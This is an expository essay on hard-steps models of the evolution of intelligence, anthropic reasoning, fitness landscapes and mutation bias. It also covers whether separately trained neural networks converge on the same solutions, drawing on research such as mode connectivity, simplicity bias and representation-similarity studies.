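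Their account still depends on the environmental changes being likely. They argue that once photosynthesis was releasing oxygen, it would probably have reached modern levels eventually. If that rise was unlikely, Earth passed through geological hard steps instead of biological ones, and we were still lucky. They say they have not falsified Carter's model, and describe theirs as a testable alternative.

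### Replies to the 2025 paper

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each step might have happened only once conditions were right. But he objects that the new model, unlike a hard-steps model, doesn't explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced or why the typical gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left.

The spacing of the five candidates is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between them at 0.84 billion years, close to the model's prediction of 0.93 billion (5.6 ÷ 6). But that prediction is an average over many planets. On a single planet, randomly placed steps should be quite uneven, with the shortest of the six gaps averaging about 0.16 billion years and the longest about 2.3 billion. The gaps between Earth's candidates range from roughly 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, which is, if anything,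 more regular than the model predicts. Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson had also proposed even spacing as a criterion for recognizing hard steps, so it isn't independent evidence for candidates that researchers chose with its help.

A better objection is based on the time remaining. Mills and colleagues have to explain why oxygen took nearly as long to accumulate as the biosphere will last. They suggest that other planets may become habitable for human-like life much faster. If many do, Carter's puzzle returns, because we should expect to find ourselves on one of those planets.

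Hanson also thinks that civilizations that spread visibly across space must be extremely rare, since we see none. He estimates one per million galaxies. If no past step was hard, either Earth-like starting conditions are rare or something still ahead of us almost always prevents such expansion. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because so little searching has been done. That answer is reasonable for faint radio signals, but weaker for civilizations large enough to change the appearance of whole galaxies.

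In Carter's hard-steps model, the chance of intelligence grows as a power of a star's lifetime. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) points out that most observers should then live around small red stars, which last far longer than the Sun, so our position around a yellow star would be highly atypical. The model avoids this problem if planets around red stars are mostly uninhabitable, but astronomers don't yet know whether they are.

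Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) reports that Watson has proposed a compromise, a model that includes both the environmental delays and the hard steps. The physicist Paul Davies told the magazine that the case was "far from proven either way". He considers the origin of life the biggest unknown because nobody knows what process produced the first life, whereas the later steps happened by Darwinian evolution.

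Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, return to something close to Carter's original pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, they argue, a code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and the code in turn helps to specify or maintain that machinery. Genes, for example, encode the molecules that translate genes into proteins. Both parts have to become stable together, and most populations that come close may drift away again. They present this as a conjecture. Mutual dependence alone doesn't make a transition improbable, because a crude code and a crude interpreter might improve each other gradually. To show that a transition is improbable, they would need to estimate how often populations complete it.

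Observations of distant planets' atmospheres may settle part of the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects astronomers to find only signs of life like those of the early Earth, before oxygen accumulated. Finding abundant oxygen produced by life would be strong evidence that the steps up to photosynthesis were not hard, but we still wouldn't know whether the step from animals to engineers was.

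### From evolved intelligence to feasible AI

Several people have used our own evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, which birds had shown to be possible long before engineers managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out a version of the argument with four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not especially hard for evolution.
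3. If evolution could do it without great difficulty, engineers should not find it extremely hard to build a machine as intelligent as a person.
4. If engineers don't find it extremely hard, they will probably succeed fairly soon.

Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are. Engineers have foresight and theory, which natural selection lacks, but far less time and far fewer trials. Someone very optimistic about engineers doesn't need the argument, because such engineers could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives nuclear fission and supersonic flight as examples of things relatively hard for evolution and relatively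 easy for us.

Another version replaces cleverness with computing power. If evolution needed only a reasonable amount of luck, programmers could rerun it in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom start from about 10²⁴ neurons in the world's insects and raise the figure to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. A simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of nervous systems into a single year, the computer would need to perform

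10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Simulating the evolution of nervous systems in a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, depending on how neurons are modeled. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform about 10¹⁶. Programmers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, since much of natural selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so this version of the argument doesn't establish much.

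Both versions need the second premise, which is open to doubt because of the observation selection effect. In an extreme example, Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as we do. Sonar is different, Shulman notes, because people could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. Its existence here is therefore some evidence that it isn't terribly hard to evolve.

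### How to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what to do with evidence that observers were certain to have. The two main proposals give different answers to the following puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up, knowing all this, and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

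The self-sampling assumption treats you as randomly chosen from the observers who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent are if it lands tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms should make you about 99 per cent confident of heads.

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails each have a probability of 50 per cent.

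Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves if the group we are sampled from consists of evolved civilizations. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence against intelligence being extremely rare. If a hypothesis implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as its rival does, its odds relative to that rival increase by the same factor, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. But the assumption doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence arises quickly everywhere, because few observers would then find themselves on a planet as old as ours with no sign of neighbours.

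The same disagreement occurs over the origin of life. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns that life's early appearance on Earth need not mean that life starts easily, since later steps may have been so slow that only planets with an early start produced observers. Carter held that the existence of life on Earth doesn't show how easily life begins, because we would observe it either way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection by Whitmire, who thinks we should assess the evidence as if we didn't yet know that Earth has life, in which case life here was more probable if life begins easily. That calculation would be right for a planet chosen in advance, but we are considering Earth because we live here, which was Carter's reason for discounting the evidence.

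Both assumptions have problems. The self-indication assumption implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. The self-sampling assumption gives different answers depending on which observers we count as the relevant group. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can more or less take premise 2 for granted. Everyone else has to look for evidence that we weren't bound to find just because we exist.

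### Clever animals outside the human line

Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't require intelligence to have evolved separately in crows, elephants or octopuses. Their abilities are therefore evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom think this rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

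Some of the bias remains because these animals all inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with us, and we would not exist if neurons had not evolved. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made nervous systems unusually easy to extend. Even if only one planet in a billion produced such an ancestor, its descendants could all be clever, and we could not tell from them how rare the ancestor was.

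Different intelligent animals may also have benefited from the same later luck. Older fossil measurements suggest that the largest brains relative to body size hardly grew during the age of dinosaurs and began to grow after the asteroid impact. If dinosaurs had been holding other animals back, elephants depended on the impact for their success, as we did. Octopuses are a better test, since there is less reason to think that dinosaurs held them back.

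Another difficulty is that an animal's intelligence may depend on a design that can't be extended. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't transfer easily to other tasks. A crow's brain might likewise work very well for a crow but have a design that couldn't evolve into anything more intelligent. In that case, the number of times crow-like intelligence evolved would be weak evidence about how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve.

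Only our lineage has developed science, so the convergent evolution of clever animals doesn't show that human-level intelligence was likely to follow. Timing gives a little evidence about how many hard steps lay between the two. If there were five hard steps in all and our lineage completed the last one recently, the chance that any of the other four fell within the 6 million years since we split from chimpanzees is about 4 × 6 million ÷ 4,600 million, or 0.5 per cent. That period therefore probably included at most one hard step, but one could be enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

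### What AI progress settles

By late 2026, AI systems write working software and prove new theorems, and developers built them without rerunning a billion years of evolution. People still disagree about whether any system meets Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, which requires matching people in virtually every domain of interest. But testing these systems directly now gives better evidence of what engineers can achieve than the history of apes does, so the argument from evolution is much less needed for that purpose.

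Engineers' progress in AI doesn't prove that intelligence is easy to evolve. Premise 3 is that whatever is easy for evolution is feasible for engineers, and the reverse doesn't follow. AI progress is some evidence against the idea that workable algorithms for intelligence are extremely rare. But an animal with a larger brain also needs more food and a longer childhood, and developers don't face those constraints.

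Today's leading systems also learned from human writing, a product of the cumulative culture that Powell considers the rarest part of human intelligence. Their success shows what a network can achieve once such a culture exists. A better test of whether evolution tends to produce such a culture would be to start a population of artificial agents without human data and see whether they build up something like science over many generations. Nobody has yet reported a population that did.

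## Fitness landscapes and why selection repeats some outcomes

Whether separate populations evolve the same traits depends partly on how mutations combine to affect fitness. Biologists picture this with a fitness landscape, which maps each genotype to its reproductive success in a given environment. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. Each genotype is a location, its fitness is the height of the ground, and a mutation is a step to a neighbouring location. When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population moves only uphill, one step at a time, and stops when it reaches a peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. A landscape with many peaks is called rugged.

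### A landscape with three mutations

Suppose a population has a fitness of 100 and can acquire three mutations, A, B and C, in any order. The table describes two possible landscapes, which differ only in how the mutations affect fitness when combined.

| Mutations present | Fitness, first landscape | Fitness, second landscape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A | 120 | 120 |
| B | 110 | 110 |
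| C | 110 | 110 |
| A and B | 130 | 105 |
| A and C | 130 | 105 |
| B and C | 120 | 150 |
| A, B and C | 140 | 130 |

In the first landscape, each mutation adds a fixed amount to fitness, regardless of which other mutations are present. The three mutations can arise in six orders. Fitness rises at every step in all six, and every population ends at a fitness of 140.

In the second landscape the mutations interact (epistasis). B and C each help on their own, but either one reduces fitness from 120 to 105 if A is already present. A population that acquires A first is therefore stuck at 120. A population that acquires B or C first can add the other and reach 150, where A would be harmful. So the landscape has two peaks, and the first mutation to spread determines which one the population reaches.

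A mutation's chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its advantage. A has twice the advantage of B or C, so it comes first in about half of the populations, and those populations end on the lower peak. Strong selection makes the outcome worse here, because the most helpful first step leads to the lower peak. The starting point also matters, since a population that began with all three mutations could improve only by losing A and would always reach 150.

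Something similar happened to Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria, whose early adaptations to glucose made citrate use harmful for a time. But epistasis doesn't always create a second peak. If B and C helped less when A was present, but still helped, every population would end in the same place. A second peak requires sign epistasis, where a mutation is helpful or harmful depending on which other mutations are present. Even then, there may be only one peak, with fewer paths to it.

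### Five mutations in 120 orders

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations that together make *E. coli* about 100,000 times as resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. All five are in the gene for an enzyme that breaks down such drugs, and they can arise in 120 different orders. The group built all 32 combinations of the mutations, measured the resistance each one gave, and checked which orders raised resistance at every step. Only 18 did, and each of the other 102 includes at least one step that selection would not favour.

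Four of the five mutations help in some combinations and not in others. One, G238S, makes the enzyme much better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable. It doesn't increase resistance on its own, but increases it more than 20-fold once G238S is present.

The 18 open orders were far from equally likely. Weinreich and colleagues estimated the probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If every available helpful mutation is equally likely to spread next, half of all populations would follow one of four orders. If larger improvements are more likely to spread, which is more realistic, half would follow one of two. The ten most likely orders account for about 90 per cent of populations on the first assumption and 99 per cent on the second.

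Weinreich and colleagues suggested that the "protein tape of life" may be largely reproducible, though in their experiment it is the route that repeats. Their landscape has a single peak, so every population would reach the same genotype whichever route it took. They also chose these five mutations because the combination was known to work well, so the experiment can't show that bacteria exposed to cefotaxime would find this genotype instead of some other defence.

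The count of 18 also depends on which routes are allowed. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, found that allowing mutations with no effect on resistance opened many more routes, but had much less effect on the chance that two populations would follow the same one. Weinreich and colleagues also counted only direct routes, on which each mutation occurs once and stays, and allowing detours would add more. *E. coli* has proteins that control its genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA, and *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* measures how well different stretches work. Uphill routes to a peak were on average 1.5 to 1.8 steps longer than the most direct route.

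### Ridges in many dimensions

*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes Wright's concern that on a rugged landscape selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while innumerable higher peaks remain out of reach.

The image of mountains may exaggerate how easily evolution gets stuck on a local peak, because a walker on a mountain can move in only two dimensions. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours, since each letter can change into any of three others, and the gene is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them.

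The evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets argued that fit genotypes in such spaces usually form connected ridges. In the simplest model, each genotype is randomly either viable or not. If one in 1,000 is viable, each viable version of our gene has about three viable neighbours on average, each of those has about three more, and so on. A population can then cross the whole space one mutation at a time while staying viable. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review, explains that such a connected network of viable genotypes exists whenever the viable fraction is above a threshold. For a gene of this length, the threshold is roughly one in 3,000.

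*A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* treats the unfit genotypes as holes in this network. A population climbs out of a hole, then wanders along the ridges. Two populations that wander far enough apart can end up on opposite sides of a hole. Crosses between them are then unfit, and the two have become separate species.

Ridges make a population less likely to get trapped at an inferior genotype, but they don't make evolution more repeatable. Nothing brings two wandering populations back to the same genotype, so they may stay equally fit while becoming more and more different. The model is also crude, because it ignores small differences in fitness, which selection can act on in a large population, and assigns viability at random, even though similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness.

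### Large measured landscapes

Biologists can now measure landscapes thousands of times larger than Weinreich's. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues reported the fitness of nearly all 262,144 versions of a nine-letter stretch of an *E. coli* gene in the presence of the antibiotic trimethoprim. They found 514 peaks, most of them less fit than ordinary *E. coli*. Yet when they simulated evolution from random starting genotypes, 76.5 per cent of populations reached one of the 74 highest peaks. Wright's worry was largely unfounded, at least for this stretch of DNA.

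It was much harder to predict which high peak a population would reach. A thousand simulated populations that started from the same genotype typically ended on about 30 different high peaks, and on average only 36 per cent of them reached the most common one. However, all 74 high peaks had one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position in the protein. It was therefore usually possible to predict that a population would end up with one of those two amino acids, but not which exact genotype it would have. The populations in Lenski's flasks likewise had similar fitness but different DNA.

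How often populations reach high peaks depends on the landscape. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the analysis and added five other measured landscapes. The share of populations that reached the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 per cent, for a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, to 96.9 per cent. In their simulations, the share was lower on more rugged landscapes. They also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which had described its landscape as about as rugged as a random one. By their count, it has only 9 to 35 per cent as many peaks as a random landscape, depending on the method of comparison, so its high success rate is unsurprising.

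Ruggedness isn't a perfect guide either. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* describes a mutation that made a landscape of antibody variants more rugged but made its highest peak easier to reach.

All these landscapes cover only a few positions in a gene or protein. Li and Zhang point out that real landscapes have orders of magnitude more positions, and that a peak inaccessible in a small landscape may be accessible in a very large one. Measurements of larger landscapes have too many gaps to show whether Gavrilets's ridges are common in nature.

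### Bias in what mutations produce

A fitness landscape describes how selection would act on a variant once mutation has produced it. Mutation produces some variants far more often than others.

The clearest evidence comes from RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. A strand of RNA folds back on itself when its letters pair up, and a program can predict the pattern of pairs, called the fold, from the sequence. The roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 letters produce only 11,219 folds, and a small minority of those folds account for most of the sequences.

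Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long a population takes to discover a new fold. In the simplest case, the median number of generations is

T ≈ 0.69 / (NLμφ)

N is the population size, L the sequence length, μ the mutation rate per letter, and φ the probability that a mutation produces the fold in question. A fold that mutations produce 10,000 times less often than another takes 10,000 times as long to appear. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, the most common folds appeared within about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the folds within reach had still not appeared, and they estimated that finding all of them would take over 10 trillion generations.

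They then simulated a competition between two folds, both fitter than the one the population started with. Mutations produced the first about 45 times as often as the second, and the first was much more likely to take over, even when the second was far fitter. Roughly, how often a fold takes over depends on how often it arises multiplied by its chance of spreading. If the second fold has ten times the fitness advantage of the first, it has about ten times the chance of spreading, so the first still takes over about 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 times as often.

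These populations failed to find the better fold because no variant with that fold had appeared for selection to favour. No valley blocked them, unlike the populations stuck at 120 in the three-mutation example. The bias can also help a population. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* describes simulations in which populations reached the highest fitness more often when more genotypes produced the fittest fold.

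### Why simple forms are common

Some forms may be common because they take fewer genetic instructions to build. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey is extremely unlikely to type "01" 500 times in a row. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, an instruction of 21 characters is enough to print the same thousand digits. The monkey is still unlikely to type that instruction, but far more likely than to type the digits themselves. Genes are also instructions, in the sense that development turns them into a form. A form made of repeated parts needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary, so more genotypes produce it.

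Johnston and colleagues tested this in a computer model where square tiles stick together, a simplified version of the way proteins assemble into larger complexes. About 13 million 16-tile shapes are possible, and only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetrical classes. Those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the 16-tile shapes that evolved. Selection can't explain this, because fitness depended only on the number of tiles.

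Real protein complexes are also far more symmetrical than they would be if every possible arrangement were equally likely. This is weaker evidence than the RNA results, because symmetry might help a protein do its job. Johnston and colleagues generated random RNA sequences of 30 letters and estimated how often each fold would arise without selection. These estimates correlated fairly well (0.71) with how often the same folds occur in a database of natural RNA. The natural sequences used only 17,603 of about 3 million possible folds, and these tended to be simple.

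It is less clear how far this extends to whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias toward simplicity in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes, but says that clear evidence will be harder to find in real development. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in complex traits that many genes affect.

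### Three reasons for the same outcome

When evolution keeps producing the same outcome, that outcome may be the best one, the only one populations could reach, or the one mutations produced most often. Only the first explanation supports a claim about optimal design.

Selection can produce the same outcome every time even when a fitter one exists. Suppose that in the second landscape in the table, B and C each reduce fitness to 95 on their own, and every other value stays the same. Every population that starts without mutations will now acquire A and stop at 120, although B and C together would still give 150. Someone who watched a thousand replays would see the same result each time and might well mistake it for the best one possible.

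Several kinds of evidence can help separate these explanations. If populations with very different starting points reach the same outcome, the lack of other peaks near one starting point can't fully explain it. Random sampling without selection, as in the RNA work, shows how much of the pattern could come from bias alone. Showing that an outcome is best requires measuring the alternatives. Weinreich and colleagues did this, but only for 32 genotypes against one drug.

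A bias toward simple forms also complicates Powell and Mariscal's test of independence, which is based on whether lineages share developmental machinery. Two lineages that share no machinery could still both evolve a simple form because simple forms are easy to produce.

Predictions about AI depend on why a trait recurs. If it is the best solution to a problem, we have reason to expect other effective searches to find it too. If it was the only solution evolution could reach one helpful mutation at a time, that prediction fails, because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's parameters at once. A bias toward simplicity might carry over to AI, since Johnston and colleagues point to a similar bias in neural networks, but a trait that recurs because it is simple need not be better than the alternatives.

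## Loss landscapes and what separately trained networks share

A loss landscape maps each setting of a network's parameters to its error on the training objective. Training moves downhill on it, whereas a population moves uphill on a fitness landscape, but this difference in direction is just a convention. Other differences affect whether separate searches end in the same place.

Gradient descent doesn't have to wait for helpful mutations, but it follows the local slope, so it won't take a route to a better region if that route starts uphill. However, it gets trapped only where the loss rises in every direction, and a network with a million parameters has a million independent directions in which the loss might fall. Gavrilets made a similar argument about genes.

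A population has to survive every step of its evolution, while a network can keep training after a step that makes it worse. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models. The loss spiked in two of them, and training continued. Developers can also hold a network's objective fixed, while the fitness of a genotype changes whenever predators, parasites or the climate do.

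Finally, many networks have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. The equation w = 3 has one solution, but v + w = 3 has a line of them. In the same way, a network with a million parameters that has to fit 50,000 examples typically has a vast connected set of solutions that all fit the data perfectly. This doesn't carry over directly to language models. The largest networks in *PolyPythias* had 410 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, far too many to fit exactly.

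### Paths between separate solutions

Two networks that start from different random parameters end with different parameters, even if they train on the same data. Averaging their parameters usually gives a network that performs terribly, so the straight line between the two solutions crosses a region of high loss. For a long time, this suggested that each run ended in its own valley.

In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found curved paths between the solutions of separately trained networks along which the loss stays almost as low as at the ends. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a solution that training finds. These paths resemble the connected ridges that Gavrilets expected in fitness landscapes.

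The straight line between two trained networks' weights can pass through networks that perform badly, even when a curve between them does not. A tiny network shows how the line can fail. Each of its two units multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. A unit with weight 1 responds to positive inputs and a unit with weight −1 to negative ones, so their outputs add up to the absolute value of x. Another training run might learn the same two units in the opposite order. The midpoint between the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), which gives a network that outputs zero for every input.

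Adding an idle third unit lets the two original units swap places without the network ever making an error. We can give the third unit a weight of 1 and gradually increase its output's contribution while reducing the first unit's, keeping the total unchanged. The first unit can then replace the second in the same way, and the second can replace the third.

The two solutions in this example were the same solution with its units in a different order. A layer of just 10 units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways without changing what the network computes. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one trained network to match another's as closely as possible. For wide networks that classified small images, the barrier on the straight line between the two almost disappeared, but the method worked much less well for narrow ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*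 (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this and related work as evidence that networks with the same architecture often end up in the same basin.

Comparing raw parameters therefore exaggerates how much separate runs differ. But networks along a path of low loss don't necessarily behave alike, because the loss is measured only on inputs like those in training. Also in 2022, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues compared text classifiers that had learned the same task from the same data. The classifiers fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along a straight line between two classifiers in the same cluster, but rose along a line between two in different clusters. On unfamiliar kinds of sentence, the classifiers in one cluster largely ignored word order, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

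### Simplicity bias

Ard Louis helped to show that random RNA sequences produce some folds far more often than others, and he looked for a similar bias in neural networks. In 2019 he, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chico Camargo studied a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions from combinations to answers.

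They set the parameters at random billions of times and recorded which function the network computed. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and these tended to be simple, in the sense that a short description could specify all 128 answers. The probability P of a function f had an upper limit of roughly

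P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) measures the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. Some simple functions are rare too, because the formula gives only a maximum.

In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, compared how often gradient descent reached a given function with how often randomly chosen parameters produced it, counting only random networks that fitted the training data. The two frequencies matched closely. On these small problems, much of what separate runs had in common came from the way parameters map to functions and did not depend on anything special about gradient descent.

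Of the three reasons a search may repeat an outcome, this one is that the search produces that outcome most often. It gives some reason to expect separately trained networks to reach the same answer, but not to expect that answer to be right, since the simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut that fails elsewhere. The bias also depends on the network's design, so developers have some control over it. In some networks, for example, it weakens when the starting weights are large.

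### Small networks with readable algorithms

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Researchers can sometimes work out how a small network computes its function by examining its parameters.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda compared separately trained networks that had learned group operations. A group operation combines two actions into a third, just as one shuffle of five cards followed by another amounts to a single shuffle. They concluded that the networks turned each action into a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiplied the matrices. Mathematicians have a complete list of the basic sets of matrices that work for a given group, and every network used some from this list. Which sets a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied arbitrarily between training runs.

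Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six items and reported a different algorithm, which sorts shuffles into classes. So researchers can disagree about which algorithm even very small networks use, and a claim that networks converged on an algorithm depends on having identified it correctly.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small networks learn it in at least two ways. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle.

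The first algorithm, called the Clock, adds angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

The second method, the Pizza, uses the midpoint of the two numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every such line. The networks compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

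Networks with ordinary attention generally used the Clock, while networks whose attention weighed both numbers equally used the Pizza. Small changes in the settings or starting parameters could change the algorithm, and some networks used both at once. In 2025 Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed the distinction, arguing that both kinds of network form representations with equivalent geometry and carry out the same algorithm. The circles recurred across networks with varying details, and whether the outcomes count as the same depends on the level of description, as it does with the aye-aye and the woodpecker.

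### Runs that differ only by chance

In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported the best-known example of variation between runs. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small added layer.

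All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if both use the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

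The training data contained too few examples that penalized the shortcut of assuming one sentence follows from another when they share words, so runs that relied on it to different degrees could fit the data equally well. Lenski's bacteria were similarly much more alike on glucose, the food they evolved on, than on other foods. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so we can infer little about current models from the range of 0 to 66 per cent. The cause of that variation still applies, though, because no training set covers every situation in which people will use a model.

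Unlike the BERT copies, which all started from one trained network, the networks in *PolyPythias* were trained from scratch, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. A seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly stable. Accuracy differed little between seeds, and the only outliers were the two runs in which the loss had spiked. The networks began to give sensible answers at about the same stage whatever their size, and information about grammar and meaning developed along much the same course.

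Individual answers were less repeatable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If each network chooses each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two networks give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

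Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then fell as the networks improved. Perhaps the networks all relied at first on simple cues, such as how common a word is, and then found different ways to go beyond them. But they did no better than chance on the harder tests, so some of the disagreement must have come from guessing. More accurate networks have less room to disagree, because two that each answer 95 per cent of questions correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent.

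### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Nobody can yet work out the full algorithm that a large network uses, so researchers compare the networks' representations instead. A representation is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that a layer produces for an input. The individual numbers mean different things in different networks, but researchers can compare which inputs receive similar lists in each network.

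Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions.

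To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model represents the images and the language model represents the captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many were the same:

overlap = shared neighbours ÷ 10

The score is the average over all items. By this measure, language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

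The overlap was modest. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135, meaning that an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Under the hypothesis, this figure should keep rising as models improve. Huh and colleagues accept that it may have a limit, because different senses capture different information. Touch, for instance, can convey shape but not colour.

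The models are also not independent, since they have similar architectures and learn from data that people produced. Their agreement could reflect either reality or what people like to photograph and write about.

### Why larger networks look more alike

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the items at once. For each network, a table records how similar the network's representations are for every pair of items. CKA is roughly the correlation between the two tables.

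Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the size of the networks even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. If we give a small number of items long lists of random numbers, the items all end up about equally far apart. Two tables of these distances look alike because neither contains any real pattern. The effect grows with the ratio of width to the number of items, which reached 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated.

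The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 scores, and the highest of them will tend to be high by chance.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with the wrong text, and repeat the whole analysis many times. Any similarity that remains is spurious. If τ is a threshold that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

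(raw score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ. Suppose a large network scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, and a small one scores 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1. The large one looks more similar before calibration, but its calibrated score is 0.17 and the small one's is 0.22.

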